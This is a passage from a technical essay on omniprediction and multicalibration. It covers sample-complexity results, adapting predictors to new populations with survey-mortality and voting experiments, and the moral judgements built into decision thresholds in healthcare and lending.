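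2. Multicalibration means that the rival's actions are almost uncorrelated with outcomes among people with the same score. The two averages are therefore nearly equal, and replacing both with a single action adds little cost.
3. The best single action for a set of people of whom a share $v$ have outcome 1 is the one that the omnipredictor's user already takes.

The clinic with a score of 0.4 for all 4,000 patients shows what goes wrong without multicalibration. If missed cases and false alarms count equally, the clinic screens nobody and misses 1,600 cases. A rule that screens only older men finds 600 of these cases but raises 400 false alarms, so it makes 1,400 errors in total. Adding older men to the collection of groups on which the score must be calibrated removes this rule's advantage.

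The guarantee is loose. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a loss of 4 for a missed case, it allows an extra loss of 0.08 per patient, compared with a total of 0.47 in the table above. The allowance for a single group is larger, roughly in inverse proportion to the group's size. However, multicalibration for a few simple rules also covers weighted sums of them, though the error grows with the weights. In the example with two features, calibration with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone is enough for near-best decisions at any fixed ratio of losses.

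### Fewer records, more tasks

Later work found a shorter proof, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) builds on it. The proof compares real outcomes with simulated ones, as in auditing. If outcomes were random draws based on the scores, the scores would be exact, and no rival could do better than a user who acts on them. Suppose that switching from simulated to real outcomes changes the user's average loss by at most $\varepsilon$, and likewise for each rival. Then the user's average loss on real outcomes is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the best rival's. This argument doesn't need convex loss functions. Dwork and colleagues note that calibration and multiaccuracy are enough, although the multiaccuracy has to cover a collection built from both the rivals and the loss functions.

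Users need less than full calibration. Okoroafor and colleagues show that the scores' errors only have to cancel out on each side of every possible threshold. For example, a predictor might give 100 different scores, each to 1% of people, that are alternately too high and too low by 0.05. Its calibration error is 0.05, but the errors below any threshold nearly cancel, adding up to at most 0.0005 when averaged over the whole population. A user with a cutoff loses very little, because few people score close enough to it for the errors to change how they are treated.

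This weaker requirement takes much less data. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the complexity of the rival rules.

| Aim | Growth in records needed | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best decisions for one known cost function | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy together | at least $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ | 100,000 |
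| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 million |

So serving a whole family of loss functions takes about as many records as serving one. The third row comes from Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, who explain it as a tension between calibration and multiaccuracy. Checking calibration requires many people at each score, and therefore few different scores, while multiaccuracy can require finer distinctions. In their tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, methods that first aimed for calibration did worse than those that aimed directly at good decisions.

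Okoroafor and colleagues' predictor is randomised, but Gibbs and Tibshirani construct a deterministic one that needs about as little data. Noarov and Roth also extend their deterministic method to omniprediction. They turn the guarantee into a list of tests, which stays short because a predictor with $m$ different scores has only $m+1$ thresholds that lead to different decisions.

Users often care about different people as well as different losses. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where an intensive-care doctor has to act quickly and an actuary needs precise probabilities, and the two are responsible for different but overlapping groups of patients. The paper's panpredictor lets each user make near-best decisions within their own group. For a group that makes up a share $P$ of the population, the allowed extra loss is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{P}$,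 or $5\varepsilon$ for a group of 4%. Learning the panpredictor takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ records with randomised scores and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ without.

As Okoroafor points out, these guarantees don't directly yield multicalibration, so a builder who wants fair scores should be careful about choosing the less demanding option. An omnipredictor can support good decisions on average even if the same score means different things in different groups, which could mislead a patient who reads their own score. There is also little practical experience with these methods. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog in 2024, was sceptical of theorists who suggested that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could "just use a multicalibrated model". She doubted that there would be enough data for problems with many features or many possible diagnoses. The newer results reduce the data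 needed in theory, but the evidence for them is still mostly mathematical.

### Estimates for a new population

A predictor may also be used on a population it was not trained on. Suppose one hospital has outcomes for its patients, and a second hospital has only its patients' features and wants to know how many will fall ill. At the first hospital, 80% of patients are under 50. Of these, 10% fall ill, compared with 40% of the older patients, so the overall rate is 16%. At the second hospital, 60% of patients are 50 or over. If the risk within each age group is the same as at the first hospital, the second hospital's overall rate is 28%.

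The standard method is propensity-score reweighting. An analyst compares the features of the two populations, estimates how over- or underrepresented each kind of patient is in the first hospital's records, and weights those records to match the second population. Here each younger patient gets a weight of one half and each older patient a weight of three. The analyst must compute new weights for every new hospital.

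Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, propose training one predictor and averaging its scores over the patients of any new hospital. Let $w(x)$ be the weight that turns the source population $s$ into the target population $t$. If people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both places, then

$$\mathbb{E}_t[f(x)-y]=\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(x)\,(f(x)-y)\bigr].$$

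The right side is the error of the average score in a reweighted group, where some members can count more than others. If $w$ is in the collection, multiaccuracy keeps this error below $\alpha$, and the builder does not have to see the target population. A predictor that gives everyone 0.16 is right on average at the first hospital but 12 points too low at the second. It fails multiaccuracy if the collection includes the weights of one half and three.

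The builder doesn't know the future weights, so they require agreement under every weighting of some type, such as all those a logistic regression could produce. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any target, the resulting estimate is worse than reweighting of that type by at most $\alpha$ plus a term for how badly the best available weighting fits the real shift. Full multicalibration gives a stronger guarantee but isn't necessary for this one.

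### The survey experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys linked to death records. They used data from 20,050 adults in the first survey to estimate 15-year mortality among 19,738 adults in the second. The surveys sampled different mixes of people, and mortality was 27.7% in the first and 17.6% in the second. The table gives the size of each method's error in percentage points.

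| People | Source average, unadjusted | Reweighting, one model | Reweighting, a model per group | Random forest | Random forest, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Men | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Women | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
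| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

The corrected forest, which never used the second survey in training, beat reweighting overall. A hybrid method that trained a forest on reweighted data did slightly better, with an error of 0.35, but it needs data from the target. Most of the improvement over the unadjusted average came from the forest itself. The correction roughly halved the remaining error and helped most groups, though not people aged 75 and over. For young adults, an error of 1.76 points is still large, since only 2.2% of them died. Reweighting with a separate model for each group did as well or better for Black and Hispanic people, but it requires fitting all those models.

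In a second experiment with much larger shifts, Kim and colleagues used 31,319 interviews from online opt-in surveys to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election, in target populations they made increasingly unlike the source. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied widely. A predictor corrected with ridge regression, a type of linear model, had low error and its estimates varied less. One corrected with decision trees did well when a tree described the shift, but had considerable error when a logistic model described it. An adaptable predictor is therefore "universal" only for the kinds of shift its builder allowed for.

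### The assumption behind the transfer

Several papers extend the idea from averages to other tasks. *HappyMap* (2023) covers predictions for individuals and estimates of their uncertainty in unseen populations, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) covers the effects of treatments. Ye and Li (2026) prove more general guarantees and allow training data from several sources. Consistent with the voting experiment, they find that success depends on how well the learned class can represent the weights.

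These extensions all make the strong assumption that only the mix of people changes, while outcomes for people with given features stay the same. If the second hospital treats patients better, people with identical files will fall ill less often there, and we cannot detect this by reweighting the first hospital's records.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, try to do without this assumption by letting the groups depend on outcomes as well as features. In their simplest example, one feature helps cause the outcome and another results from it. Training might raise a person's income, and income might raise the rent they pay. The best predictor of income in the source city uses both features, but the link between income and rent may be different elsewhere. With a suitable group in the collection, only the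 predictor that uses training alone passes the multicalibration test.

Wu and colleagues prove that remapping such a predictor's scores can't improve it much in any target population the groups cover. Their method also did better than existing ones in tests on poverty, income and power consumption. But the builder has to anticipate how the relationships might change, and no predictor can satisfy some collections of this kind. The approach also gives up some agreement with the available evidence in exchange for stability in other populations. Even the source population's true probabilities can fail the test, so the approach goes beyond evidence-based fairness as Dwork and colleagues define it.

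### Where the separation is weakest

Thresholds based on losses assume that the hospital can act on every patient above them. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 4, so the hospital wants to flag 500 of the 1,000 patients in the first example, but it has nurses for only 250. It can take the 200 who score 0.7 and draw lots for 50 places among the 300 who score 0.3. If every case found is worth the same, the scores are still useful, since the hospital has only moved its cutoff and can expect to find about 155 of the 280 cases. But the omniprediction theorem covers only losses that add up person by person, and a capacity limit makes one patient's place depend on everyone else's score. Gopalan and colleagues cite a method by Rothblum and Yona that can handle losses that depend on the whole population, but only if the builder knows the loss function in advance. Liu and colleagues add that hiring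 more staff may do more good than reallocating scarce places, and that predictive tools can help legitimize cost-cutting.

A deeper problem arises when the decision changes the outcome. Suppose one patient has a 70% risk of illness that treatment lowers to 65%, and another has a 40% risk that treatment lowers to 10%. Sorting by risk puts the first patient ahead, but treating the second prevents six times as much illness. Liu and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that people should evaluate predictors as interventions. The defenders' best reply is to predict two outcomes for each person, one with treatment and one without, and apply costs to the difference. *Multi-CATE* starts from such estimates. This keeps prediction separate from the decision but requires much more from the data. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so the builder needs a randomised trial or a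 good reason to believe that the records contain whatever determined who got treatment in the past.

The guarantees also assume that users act as if the scores were true probabilities. A doctor who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, but ignores every score below 0.5, has a total loss of 620 in the first example instead of 470. An organisation can reduce this problem by agreeing on how bad each kind of error is and showing doctors a recommended action instead of a score, but they may still ignore the recommendation. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely disregarded suggestions about which employment programme would help each jobseeker most. Users may also ignore alerts that are too frequent. In an external test, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool, raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those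 with sepsis. A more accurate predictor would help there, but users might still ignore it.

Harms that differ between people are easier to accommodate. If a false alarm costs a patient a day's wages, making it twice as harmful as usual, the threshold rises from 0.2 to $2/(2+4)=1/3$. Dwork and colleagues extend omniprediction to harms that depend on a person's features, and Gopalan and colleagues show that a predictor with a rich enough collection of groups can accommodate different harms for different groups, such as age groups that respond differently to a drug. But the scores must be reliable within the groups that these harms define, and the hospital must have the relevant information on file, which it usually doesn't for something like a patient's fear of an invasive test. The hospital could tell patients their risk and let them choose, but that again raises the problem of how people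 interpret scores.

### What the decision-maker still has to justify

Even with sound scores, any decision threshold implies a judgement about how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, whether or not anyone has stated it. The lender that Hardt and colleagues studied required an 82% chance of repayment, which implies that a default costs about 4.6 times what a good loan earns ($0.82/0.18$). A lender can check that figure against its accounts. A court that detains people above some risk score is deciding how many harmless people it will jail to prevent one offence, and it can't look up that number in any dataset.

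A common threshold generally produces different error rates when groups have different base rates, so the decision-maker may want different thresholds for different groups. One possible reason to use them is that the decision's consequences differ between groups, as with the drug that affects age groups differently. Setting thresholds for this reason applies the same principle to everybody, and evidence about the drug can support or refute the claimed difference.

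Correcting for past disadvantage is another reason, and it requires a moral argument. Suppose the lender lowers its threshold to 75% for one group. If the profit from a repaid loan is 1, lending to a member of that group who scores exactly 75% earns $0.75-0.25\times4.56$ on average, a loss of about 0.39. The lender has to explain why it should accept this loss, and why an applicant from another group with the same score gets no loan.

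If a group's threshold is lowered instead because the recorded outcomes understate its true chances, the lower threshold is a poor substitute for better records. It mixes a claim about facts with a claim about values, and the scores remain wrong for anyone who later uses them for another purpose.

The decision-maker also has to justify using a predictor at all. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing it with what the organisation would otherwise do. For housing vouchers, the alternative is often a list of priority categories based on health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help. Such a list may predict outcomes badly, but it serves several purposes that a single predicted outcome does not capture.
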